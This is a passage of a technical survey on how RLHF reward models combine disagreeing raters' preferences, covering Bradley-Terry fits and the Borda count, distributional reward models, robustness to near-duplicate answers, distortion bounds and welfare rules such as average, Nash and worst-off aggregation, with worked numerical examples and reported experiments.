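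The right side is the answer's Borda total, the sum of its win shares. The left side is the total the fitted scores predict. The rest of the proof is the same as for majority labels. Adding the answer's half-win against itself to both sides makes the left side an increasing function of the answer's score. This function is the same for every answer, so one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda total.

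Only the differences between scores matter, so B's score can be set to 0. In the running example, the fitted scores are then about −0.31 for A and −1.55 for C. These scores predict the following win shares.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Each share the reward model predicts is off by about 18 points, but the two errors for each answer cancel. For A, the predicted share is too low against B and too high against C. The model therefore predicts that most people prefer B to A, although three of the five raters prefer A.

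If the starting model gives the three answers with equal probability and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives B about 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. At $\beta = 5$, it gives B 82% of the time, A 18% and C almost never.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the arguments that lead to this model. In one of them, from 1963, the model follows from requiring that the scores depend on the results only through each competitor's number of wins. The reward model therefore cannot distinguish the five raters from a population whose real win shares match the predicted ones in the table. In that population a majority would prefer B.

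A finite minimum still requires a chain of wins from every answer to every other, but a single rater's pick now counts as a win. The running example meets this condition because A sometimes beats B, B beats C, and C sometimes beats A. When the condition fails, a small penalty on large scores again makes the minimum finite without changing the order. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives the exact equation for that case.

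Comparing every pair equally often matters more. If raters compare some pairs more often than others, the fit still matches each answer's predicted wins to its actual wins, but an answer can win more because it was often compared with weak answers. If developers draw both answers in each pair independently from the same pool, the ranking follows the Borda score against a randomly drawn opponent.

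The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Halpern and colleagues find the equation above in his paper. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered both in 1952. Later authors restated the equation for contests that truly follow the model, and in 2009 Anderson and colleagues connected it to Borda voting in nearly the form proved here. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the result for human feedback, where the contestants are answers and the disagreements come from different people.

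Zermelo also found a way to calculate the scores using strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores. In each round, for every comparison involving an answer, the method divides one by the two competitors' combined strength. It then divides the answer's wins by the sum of these fractions to get the answer's new strength. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that the procedure reaches the right answer from any starting point, though often slowly. If all strengths start at 1 in the running example, the first round gives 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, which are the Borda totals, and later rounds change the gaps.

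### Maskin's defence of the Borda count

The standard objection to the Borda count is that the ranking of two options can depend on how raters rank a third. If the two raters who rank A last moved C to the bottom instead, their order would become B, A, C. No rater's preference between A and B would change, but A would now beat B by 8 points to 7.

The economist Kenneth Arrow excluded this with a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the collective ranking of two options may depend only on how individuals rank those two. His impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule satisfies this condition along with three mild ones: working for any set of preferences, respecting unanimous preferences and not simply following one person.

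The economist Maskin (2025) argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that Arrow's condition is too strict. The condition's best justification is that it prevents spoilers. In his example, 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. If only first places count, Trump wins because Rubio takes first places that would have gone to Kasich, whom 60% of voters prefer to Trump.

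An option that nobody ranks first cannot split the vote in this way, and its position in people's rankings is informative. If someone ranks C between B and A, the gap between B and A is probably wider than if C came below both. Maskin proves that this holds on average for an observer who had no reason to treat the options differently before seeing the rankings. Arrow's condition forbids a rule from using this information.

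Maskin therefore weakens the condition. The collective ranking of two options may also depend on how many other options each person places between them. The Borda count is then the only rule that satisfies the weaker condition and five undemanding ones. The rule must:

- work for any set of preferences;
- treat all people equally;
- treat all options equally;
- respond when an option gains support;
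- keep the same winner when it merges groups that each produce the same strict ranking.

Maskin also requires the rule to be continuous, which rules out sudden jumps as the shares of voters change. In the running example, three raters place A one step above B, giving A three steps in total. Two raters place B two steps above A, giving B four. B therefore wins by one step.

The original proof assumes infinitely many voters, but *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by replacing continuity with a condition that limits the effect of small changes in preferences. The other conditions are also necessary. Maskin describes a rule by Gabriel Gendler for three options that satisfies every condition except the one about merging groups, and *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies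 such alternatives to Borda.

Counting steps also assumes that people's preferences are comparable, because one person's two-step preference cancels two people's opposing one-step preferences. None of Maskin's conditions includes this assumption explicitly, but together they imply it. Someone who doubts that two steps mean the same to different raters has a reason to doubt the result.

Raters seldom rank a whole list, but the argument still applies to the pooled fit because Borda totals depend only on win shares. Developers can estimate those shares from many people who each judge a single pair. But the number of answers ranked between B and A depends on which answers developers sampled, so three paraphrases of C would count as three times as much evidence that the two raters feel strongly.

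### Merging when each comparison has one rater

Most comparisons have only one rater. Fitting one reward model to all the data still merges the raters' judgments, because a judgment about one prompt also changes the model's scores for answers to similar prompts.

Suppose 1,000 people each compare a short and a detailed answer to a different request for travel advice, and 600 choose the short one. If the network treats the requests alike, the loss is the same as for a single pair judged 1,000 times. The short answer's reward settles 0.41 above the detailed answer's, as in any three-to-two split. The model has merged the raters' preferences about length even though no two of them judged the same pair.

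A network could avoid this only by memorizing each prompt separately, and it would then be useless for new ones. Halpern and colleagues write that a reward model has to generalize to new answers, to new prompts, and from the raters to a wider population of users. A model that generalizes across prompts also merges raters, unless the prompt reveals something about the rater. If people who like short answers also write short questions, the network can partly learn both preferences.

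### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for any information that affects raters' judgments but is not given to the reward model as input. Examples include the rater's identity, the day of the judgment, instructions that told some raters to value helpfulness and others harmlessness, and random errors of judgment.

They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and each loses one unit of convenience from seeing the information, while each low-income student gains 20 units. Showing it would produce an average gain of 3.2 units per customer, but only 20%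 of the picks would favour it.

The Borda score does not reflect the size of this gain because it averages the fraction of answers that each rater ranks below a given answer. A rater's top answer counts the same whether it is slightly or enormously better than the next one. Siththaranjan and colleagues see both advantages and risks in this, since a rule that gave full weight to the strongest feelings could favour a small group with extreme views.

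They also prove that the pooled fit ranks answers by average utility, meaning the average benefit to raters, if raters' deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Some unusual distributions are exceptions. Careless mistakes may meet this condition, but the grant example does not, because the disagreement concentrates on one kind of answer.

More data does not solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters always pick the answer they value more, no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues prove a similar result for raters whose choices are noisy. With only two raters and two answers, any method's estimate of the average scores can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

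### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, shows where raters conflict. Instead of one score, the reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. If a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

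where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction measures how far the two means are apart relative to the spread, and $\Phi$ converts it into the probability that a score drawn for $a$ exceeds one drawn for $b$. In the other version, the model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

The second version can reproduce the running example exactly if it always scores B at 3 and C at 2, and scores A at 4 with probability 0.6 and at 1 with probability 0.4. A then beats B and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. The wide spread of A's scores shows that A is the answer people disagree about.

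The average is still arbitrary, however, because the comparisons show how raters split but not how strongly they feel. A's higher score could be 10 instead of 4 without changing any win share, which would raise A's average from 2.8 to 6.4, well above B's 3.

The spread remains however many judgments developers collect, so it does not measure a lack of data. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize it for a whole dataset as $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from hidden context.

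They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. Some raters chose the more helpful and honest answer and others chose the less harmful one, but the reward model does not receive information about which criterion was used. In the version with normal distributions, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The other version also had its lowest value, 0.41, on the combined data.

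A second test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. The jailbreak rate below is the percentage of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. Accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts on which the model agreed with the raters about which answer was more helpful. The cautious variants score an answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution.

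| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several scores, mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several scores, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

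The gain came from the cautious scoring rule, which penalizes answers that one group of raters would reject. Predicting a spread did not help by itself, since both distributional models had higher jailbreak rates than the ordinary one when they used the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on the cautious scores. The rule also builds in a value judgment. It suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but it could rank information about the Pell Grant lower because most students find it irrelevant.

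### A linear reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred answer higher. The pooled fit does the same when every answer has its own score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that the pooled fit can lose this guarantee when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Developers use such a reward when they freeze a language model's internal representation of an answer and train only a final layer on top. The result holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and many other convex losses.

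A simplified version of their construction has two features and three main answers. X has features (2, 1), Y has (1, 1) and Z has (0, 0). Sixty percent of the raters rank them X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 40% rank them Z, Y, X. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these rankings gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight of zero.

Suppose each answer also has a near-copy. The near-copies of X and Y have slightly less of the first feature. The near-copy of Z is at $(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon/2)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The larger group ranks answers using weights of 1 and 4 on the two features, and the smaller group uses weights of −1 and 0. Both groups therefore give the near-copy of Z a score of $\varepsilon$ and Z a score of 0, so every rater prefers the near-copy.

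When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the pooled fit scores the near-copy of Z below Z, even though every rater prefers the near-copy. The comparisons between clearly different answers still determine the weights, which stay close to 0.27 and 0, so the near-copy scores about $-0.27\varepsilon$. The raters' unanimous preference adds to the loss but has little influence on the weights, because they must also fit all the other comparisons.

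In this construction, the error is as small as the difference between the two answers. The theorem shows that a reversal can happen, not that it is common or serious. It also applies to fixed features, whereas many developers train the whole network. Halpern and colleagues cite a later result by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the failure to richer reward models.

Majority labels do not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that builds a linear ranking from majority preferences alone will sometimes contradict a preference that every rater shares. They construct a different rule that respects unanimous preferences and follows a consistent majority ranking whenever the linear model can express it.

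### Near-duplicate answers shift the scores

Near-duplicate answers can change the pooled fit even when every answer has its own freely fitted score. A language model often produces several paraphrases of the same answer, and each one is treated as a separate answer in the comparisons.

In the running example, let $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$ be the shares of A, B and C, including their paraphrases, in the pool from which developers draw answers, and suppose raters split evenly between two versions of the same answer. A's lead over B in Borda score is then

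$$0.1\,(w_A + w_B) - 0.4\,w_C$$

A comes first whenever C makes up less than a fifth of the pool. With one version of each answer, C's share is a third and B wins. If the pool has four versions of A, C's share falls to a sixth and A wins. Having four versions of B instead has the same effect, so adding copies of B can make B lose even though no rater has changed their mind.

Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust if adding an answer very similar to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and barely changes the other answers' scores. They prove that the pooled fit with a penalty on large scores is not robust, and propose giving more weight to distinctive answers. An answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. They multiply each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both answers, and the penalty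 on each score by that answer's weight.

They illustrate the weights with points in a square. If the dataset contains the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last corner at (0.9, 1) gives the near-copy a weight of about 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone. The fit is robust to near-copies if raters' opinions change gradually from one answer to a similar one.

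To test this, Procaccia and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to generate answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and to simulate three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They then made a second dataset with additional near-duplicates. The ordinary fit gave its highest average score to romance on the first dataset and to art on the second, while the weighted fit gave roughly the same scores on both.

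This test used a single prompt and simulated raters, and Procaccia and colleagues do not claim to show how often duplicates cause problems in practice. The method also needs a measure of similarity, so developers have to decide which differences between answers matter. A measure that treats a polite refusal and a rude one as near-duplicates would discount a difference that raters may care about.

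### How much average benefit can the Borda winner lose?

Comparisons do not reveal average utility, so the most one can ask is that the chosen answer not be far worse than the best one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much worse it can be. They assume that each rater values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers by their own Bradley-Terry model. The raters share a number $\eta$ that sets how decisive they are. A rater who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 73% of the time if $\eta = 1$, and 99.3% of the time if $\eta = 5$.

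Distortion is the average utility of the best answer divided by that of the chosen one, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. If training ignores the starting model and always produces the Borda winner, the distortion is at most $K^2$, where

$$K = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

The proof replaces the curved Bradley-Terry probability with straight lines above and below it. Write $U(x)$ for the average utility of answer $x$. For any two answers,

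$$\eta\left(\ell\,U(x) - \tfrac{1}{4}U(y)\right) \;\le\; P(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \eta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}U(x) - \ell\,U(y)\right)$$

where $\ell = (\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac{1}{2})/\eta$, and $K$ equals $\tfrac{1}{4}$ divided by $\ell$. The Borda winner's score is at least one half, because the average score is. The upper bound then shows that the average opponent's utility is at most $K$ times the winner's. The best answer's Borda score is also no higher than the winner's. Applying the lower bound to the best answer and the upper bound to the winner, then using the first result, shows that the best answer's utility is at most $K^2$ times the winner's.

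| Decisiveness $\eta$ | Unavoidable distortion, $K$ | Upper bound for the Borda winner, $K^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The middle column gives a limit that no voting rule can beat in the worst case if each rater judges only one pair and there are many answers. Suppose $\eta = 5$ and about 2.5% of raters value answer A at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The few strong preferences then balance the many weak ones, so raters split evenly on every pair. No rule can identify A, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other answer.

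Borda does worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion is above $K$ whenever there are at least three answers, and at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large. Nash learning, which trains the policy directly on pairwise preferences, reaches the limit.

The upper bound is reassuring only when raters who care little choose almost at random, because their choices then reflect the strength of their preferences. If raters always pick the answer they like better, however slight the difference, as in the Pell Grant example, the Borda winner's distortion has no upper bound.

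The bound also assumes the policy can move freely to the Borda winner. Real training keeps the policy near the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\eta$. In their example, most comparisons are against a popular answer, $c$, that the starting model almost never gives, so the real choice is between two other answers, $a$ and $b$. Most raters value $a$ a little and $b$ not at all, while a tiny minority values only $b$. Both usually lose to $c$, but $b$ loses slightly less often because the minority strongly prefers it. The pooled fit therefore scores $b$ above $a$, and training moves almost all the probability to $b$, although the average utility of $a$ is far higher.

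This example needs a large mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the starting model gives, so developers who sample comparisons from the starting model itself would avoid it. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the two match. If developers do not choose the answers in each pair independently, the distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed $\eta$.

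## Fit separate reward models and combine their scores during training

Fitting one reward model to all the raters' pooled judgments ranks answers in roughly the order of a Borda count, whatever the raters' reasons for disagreeing. Developers who want a different rule can instead fit one reward model to each rater or group, combine the models' scores with a formula they choose, and train one language model on the result.

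### The case for separate reward models

Only separate reward models let developers decide openly both how much each group counts and how the groups' scores combine. Suppose a company's users are split evenly between two countries, but 80% of its raters live in the first. In a pooled fit, the first country supplies 80% of the comparisons and dominates the scores. With one model per country, the company can explicitly give each country a weight of one half, and anyone who reads the formula can object to the weights. Developers can also reweight comparisons in a pooled fit, but the fit still amounts to a Borda count among the reweighted raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says more generally that a policy trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule, not society's preferences. It adds that some of the alternatives are not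 yet settled practice.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on what a group can lose under a single reward model. The bound grows as the group's share of raters shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. In their film-review example, the majority cared almost only about positive sentiment and the minority almost only about concision. After training on a single reward, the language model wrote very positive text and ignored concision.

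The bound compares the shared language model with one trained for that group alone. When groups want different things, any shared model will serve at least one group worse than a model trained only for that group. Separate reward models cannot remove this loss, but they let developers choose which groups it affects.

### From groups of raters to one policy

Developers start by grouping the raters, either by a known attribute such as country or by their picks. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, infer the groups by solving

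$$\max_{r_1,\dots,r_K}\;\sum_{i}\;\max_{k}\;\sum_{j}\log P_{r_k}(o_{ij})$$

where $o_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s $j$-th pick and $r_1,\dots,r_K$ are the reward models of $K$ groups. Each rater joins the group whose model makes that rater's picks most probable. The developers then refit the models and reassign the raters, and repeat both steps until little changes. Chakraborty and colleagues also find groups by this kind of alternation. It resembles the Dawid-Skene method, but it puts raters who keep disagreeing with the rest in a group of their own instead of giving them less weight. With two groups, it would separate the three A-raters of the running example from the other two.

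Dividing raters into more groups fits the members of each group better but leaves less data for each model. Park and colleagues reduce this problem by having all raters share one set of features, so that each rater needs only a few personal weights. Suppose 1,000 raters judge answers that a language model describes with 4,096 numbers. Giving each rater a separate weight for every number would take about 4.1 million parameters. If the raters share ten features computed from those numbers, the total falls to about 51,000.

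Even when the reward models share features, each person still has to give many judgments. Park and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method's error shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of comparisons per rater. Halving the error takes at least four times as many comparisons from each person, and recruiting more people does not help.

After fitting the reward models, developers combine the models' scores and replace $r$ in the usual training objective with the result. They could instead keep several models and merge only their answers.

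### Average, worst-off and the rules in between

The choice of formula can change the winner. In the running example, suppose the three A-raters value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other two value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. The averages are 0.60 for A, 0.94 for B and 0.20 for C, so B wins. Now suppose each rater keeps the same ranking, but the A-raters' values are 1, 0.1 and 0, and the others' are 0, 1 and 0.9. The averages are then 0.60, 0.46 and 0.36, so A wins.

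The worst-off rule scores an answer by the lowest value anyone gives it. B wins both times, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, because A and C each get a 0 from someone.

Park and colleagues connect these two rules through a single formula:

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the combined score is defined as the average. As $\alpha$ falls, low scores count for more, and the combined score approaches the lowest score. Positive values favour the raters who score an answer highest. The table shows the results for A and B, and C never gets the highest combined score.

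| Combining rule | A, if A-raters value B at 0.9 | B, if A-raters value B at 0.9 | A, if A-raters value B at 0.1 | B, if A-raters value B at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| $\alpha = -2$ | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| $\alpha = -10$ | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Worst-off | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

When the A-raters value B at only 0.1, the winner changes from A to B at about $\alpha = -4$. The raters' judgments don't determine which $\alpha$ is right, so the developers have to justify their choice.

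Nash welfare, another intermediate rule, multiplies the raters' values together. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but for a pair of raters, one from each half, the product is 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so Nash welfare favours the first. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Zhong and colleagues that learns a reward for each party and can train the policy for average, Nash or worst-off welfare.

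MaxMin-RLHF applies the worst-off rule to the whole policy instead of to each answer. Training repeatedly favours the group whose expected score is currently lowest. This allows compromises that are only possible by mixing answers. If the A-raters value B at 0.1, a policy that always gives B leaves them with 0.1. A policy that gives A 47% of the time and B 53% of the time has an expected value of 0.53 for each group, the highest possible for the worse-off group if there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

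*MPO* (2025) relates this objective to a weighted average of rewards that uses the least favourable weights. In the example, these are about 0.53 for the A-raters' model and 0.47 for the other. They don't depend on the groups' sizes, which are three and two. A group of two among a thousand raters could have the same influence, which protects small minorities but also lets a few people with extreme scores determine the result.

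### Combining opinions instead of scores

Park and colleagues also consider raters who divide 100% among the answers instead of picking one. They call such a division a probabilistic opinion and pool the opinions $P_i$ with

$$P(a) \;\propto\; \left(\sum_{i} P_i(a)^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average, at $\alpha = 0$ it gives the geometric mean, and as $\alpha$ falls further it approaches the lowest percentage. If one rater gives answer X 80% and another gives it 30%, the pooled figures for these three cases are 55%, 57% and 60%, after rescaling so that the answers' percentages sum to 100%. During training, developers draw a winner from the pooled distribution and apply DPO. Because the raters' opinions are merged before the training loss is computed, the method works much like a soft label.

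Their theorem shows that combining opinions and combining rewards produce the same result if the raters' opinions follow the Plackett-Luce model and their reward functions share a common lower bound. Plackett-Luce extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers by making the probability of choosing each answer proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward.

Rater $i$'s percentage for answer $a$ is $P_i(a) = e^{r_i(a)}/Z_i$, where $Z_i$ makes the percentages add up to 100%. If $Z_i$ is the same for every rater, it cancels, and the pooled opinion is proportional to $e^{\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 0$ it cancels even if it differs between raters. For other values of $\alpha$, combining rewards matches pooling opinions only if the $Z_i$ are equal, and giving every rater the same lowest reward does not ensure that. If both raters' lowest rewards are 0, the first scores X at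 1.39 and Y at 0, and the second scores X at 0 and Y at 0.85. Averaging still gives X 57%, but the worst-off rule scores both answers 0 and so gives each 50%, whereas pooling the opinions gave X 60%.

Only the average escapes this dependence on where each rater's scale starts. The same fact is behind a stronger objection to the other rules.

### Why comparisons support only a weighted sum

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assume that the population consists of user types, each with its own reward function, and look for a single reward to train on. They call the problem well defined if every set of rewards that fits the preference data leads to the same ranking of answers. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, the problem is well defined only if the combined reward is an affine function of the types' rewards, meaning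 a weighted sum plus a constant. This excludes the worst-off rule and Nash welfare.

The reason is that the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding 1 to all of a rater's scores changes no prediction. In the running example, when the A-raters value B at 0.1, adding 1 to the other two raters' values brings them to 1, 2 and 1.9 for A, B and C. A's lowest value rises from 0 to 1 while B's stays at 0.1, so the worst-off rule now puts A first. The averages of all three answers rise by 0.4, so their order doesn't change.

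The worst-off rule works if a convention fixes the starting points, for instance by setting each group's lowest score to 0, but that convention adds information that the comparisons do not contain. Park and colleagues' formula has the same weakness. Adding one constant to everybody's scores doesn't change its results, but adding a constant $c$ to a single rater's scores multiplies that rater's weight by $e^{\alpha c}$.

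A weighted sum also has support from welfare economics. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both choose consistently among risky prospects, that society treats people alike, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Under these conditions, social welfare is the sum of individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to put two people's utilities on the same scale, and the sum depends on the scale used.

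Shirali and colleagues consider equal weights the natural choice because any others would count people unequally. But the average can favour answers that divide people. In one of their examples, a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0, and the rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. The Borda count narrowly favours medium summaries, and so does the worst-off rule. Unlike the Borda count, the average reward does not change with the mix of answers that developers compare.

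### What the average demands of the data

Shirali and colleagues extend the proof that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal average utility. Their result covers any continuous model of how people choose, even with only two answers and two types of user. Developers therefore need to know something about who made each choice.

If each rater labels just two comparisons, developers can estimate how much the score gap between two answers varies across people. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to approximately correct the DPO loss, which otherwise treats the population as one person with the average reward.

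An exact method for DPO needs one rater of every type to judge each pair, and it uses only the pairs on which they all agree. Suppose there are two types, and the first answer leads by 2 points for one type and trails by 1 point for the other. Both raters pick it with probability 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24, and both pick the other answer with probability 0.12 × 0.73 = 0.09. The odds that a unanimous pick favors the first answer are therefore $e^{2-1} = e^{1}$, so unanimous picks follow a Bradley-Terry model of the summed rewards. Keeping only unanimous pairs can thus recover the average if the panel has exactly one member of each type. But the two types in this example agree only 32% of the time, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no exact DPO-style loss can use the remaining pairs. They conclude that developers who want both accuracy and efficient use of data must fit individual reward models,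 which takes significantly more training and storage.

### Comparing strength of feeling

Separate reward models measure how strongly people prefer an answer by how consistently they choose it. A Bradley-Terry rater who values A at 1 and B at 0.9 picks A 52% of the time, while one who values A at 1 and B at 0.1 picks A 71% of the time. With many comparisons, separate models can distinguish these two raters.

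If raters always pick the answer they like better, they produce the same data whether the A-raters think B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. Suppose the developers fit one reward model to the three A-raters and one to the other two, with the usual small penalty on large scores. By symmetry, the first model scores A, B and C at $s$, 0 and $-s$, and the second scores them at $-s$, $s$ and 0, where $s$ depends on the penalty. The averages, weighted by group size, are $0.2s$, $0.4s$ and $-0.6s$, which gives the Borda order of B, A, C in both cases.

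The result also depends on the training settings. If a lighter penalty or longer training makes the gaps in the A-raters' model more than a third larger than those in the other model, A wins. Consistency also matters, because someone who chooses more consistently than another person with the same values gets larger scores and so more weight in the average.

Developers can rescale every rater's scores to run from 0 to 1. This prevents one model from dominating just because its settings produce larger scores, but it also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. In the Pell Grant example, rescaling would make the low-income students' gain of 20 units count the same as the high-income students' loss of one, so the average would match the 80–20 majority against showing the information.

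### One comparison per rater or two

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study what developers can learn if each person answers only one or two questions. They assume that each answer has features, such as length and formality, and that a rater values an answer by a weighted sum of those features. Each rater has their own weights, which form a vector of length 1. The researchers also assume that developers can recruit as many raters as they need and can find two answers whose features differ in any chosen direction.

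One comparison from each of many raters is then enough to find the answer with the highest average value. Each comparison gives the difference between the chosen answer's features and the rejected one's. Because the pairs are chosen at random and favour no direction, a rater's differences point on average along that rater's weights. Averaging the differences across raters therefore gives the direction of the population's average weights, and that direction determines which answer has the highest average value.

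This is consistent with the result that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward. Giving every rater weights of the same length assumes that everybody feels equally strongly overall, which supplies the common scale that comparisons lack.

One comparison per rater does not show how unequally people benefit. Imagine one population in which half want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality, and another in which half want formal answers, half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. Both populations split evenly when asked to choose between a long formal answer and a short informal one, and again between a long informal answer and a short formal one. If the same people answer both questions, however, those in the first population choose the same length both times, and those in the second choose the same level of formality both times. The developers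 can then see whether length or formality divides people, which they need to know to find an answer that leaves no one badly off.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater identify the entire distribution of weights, which makes it possible to optimize any welfare function. Single comparisons are enough to identify the odd moments of the distribution, such as the average. An even moment, such as the spread, can be written in terms of products of two odd quantities, and measuring a product takes two answers from the same person. The result also holds for raters whose choices are partly random. It is a theoretical limit, and developers cannot collect a pair of answers for every direction.

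A single question asking raters only whether they strongly prefer an answer can replace both comparisons. But "strongly" must then mean the same to everyone, which brings back the problem of comparing strength of feeling. Halpern and colleagues mention other sources of information, such as asking people to pick the best of three answers and recording how long they take to decide.

Public datasets often omit the information these methods need. Ge and colleagues note that developers typically do not keep rater identifiers, so nobody can tell which picks came from the same person. Keeping an anonymous code for each rater would take little effort.

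### Tests with countries as groups

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) directly compares rules for combining scores. The researchers used 2,554 multiple-choice questions from international surveys and treated each country as a group. In federated training, each group's data stays on that group's own computers, and a central server receives only the scores. A small model for each country predicted what share of its people would choose each option, and the scores measured how closely the language model's answer matched that prediction.

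They trained a small Gemma model with four rules: the average score, the lowest score on each question, the highest score, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries with low past scores. The table shows results for ranking the options, scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting options in the right places. The baseline learned only from preferences averaged over the whole population.

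| Combining rule | Average country | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no combined reward | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Lowest score | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Highest score | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Averaging the scores helped the worst-served country slightly more than the rule designed to protect it did. Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule achieved 0.61 for the worst-served country, but their results table lists 0.61 as the rule's average.

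The adaptive rule also switches to a plain average when a fairness index reaches 0.9. Scores can still differ considerably at that point, because the index equals 0.9 when the standard deviation of the countries' scores is a third of their mean. On two of the measures that Srewa and colleagues trained on, the baseline already had an index of 0.97 or 0.98, so the adaptive weights probably never came into use. The worst-served country's rank correlation was the same under the adaptive rule and the plain average, at 0.21 on one measure and 0.19 on the other.

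A follow-up, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), raised the threshold to 0.99 and tested three small models on two surveys, one of them about demographic groups within a country. In the best of several results, the adaptive rule improved the worst-served group's score by 28% over the average. Overall alignment was higher than under the lowest-score rule in most settings.

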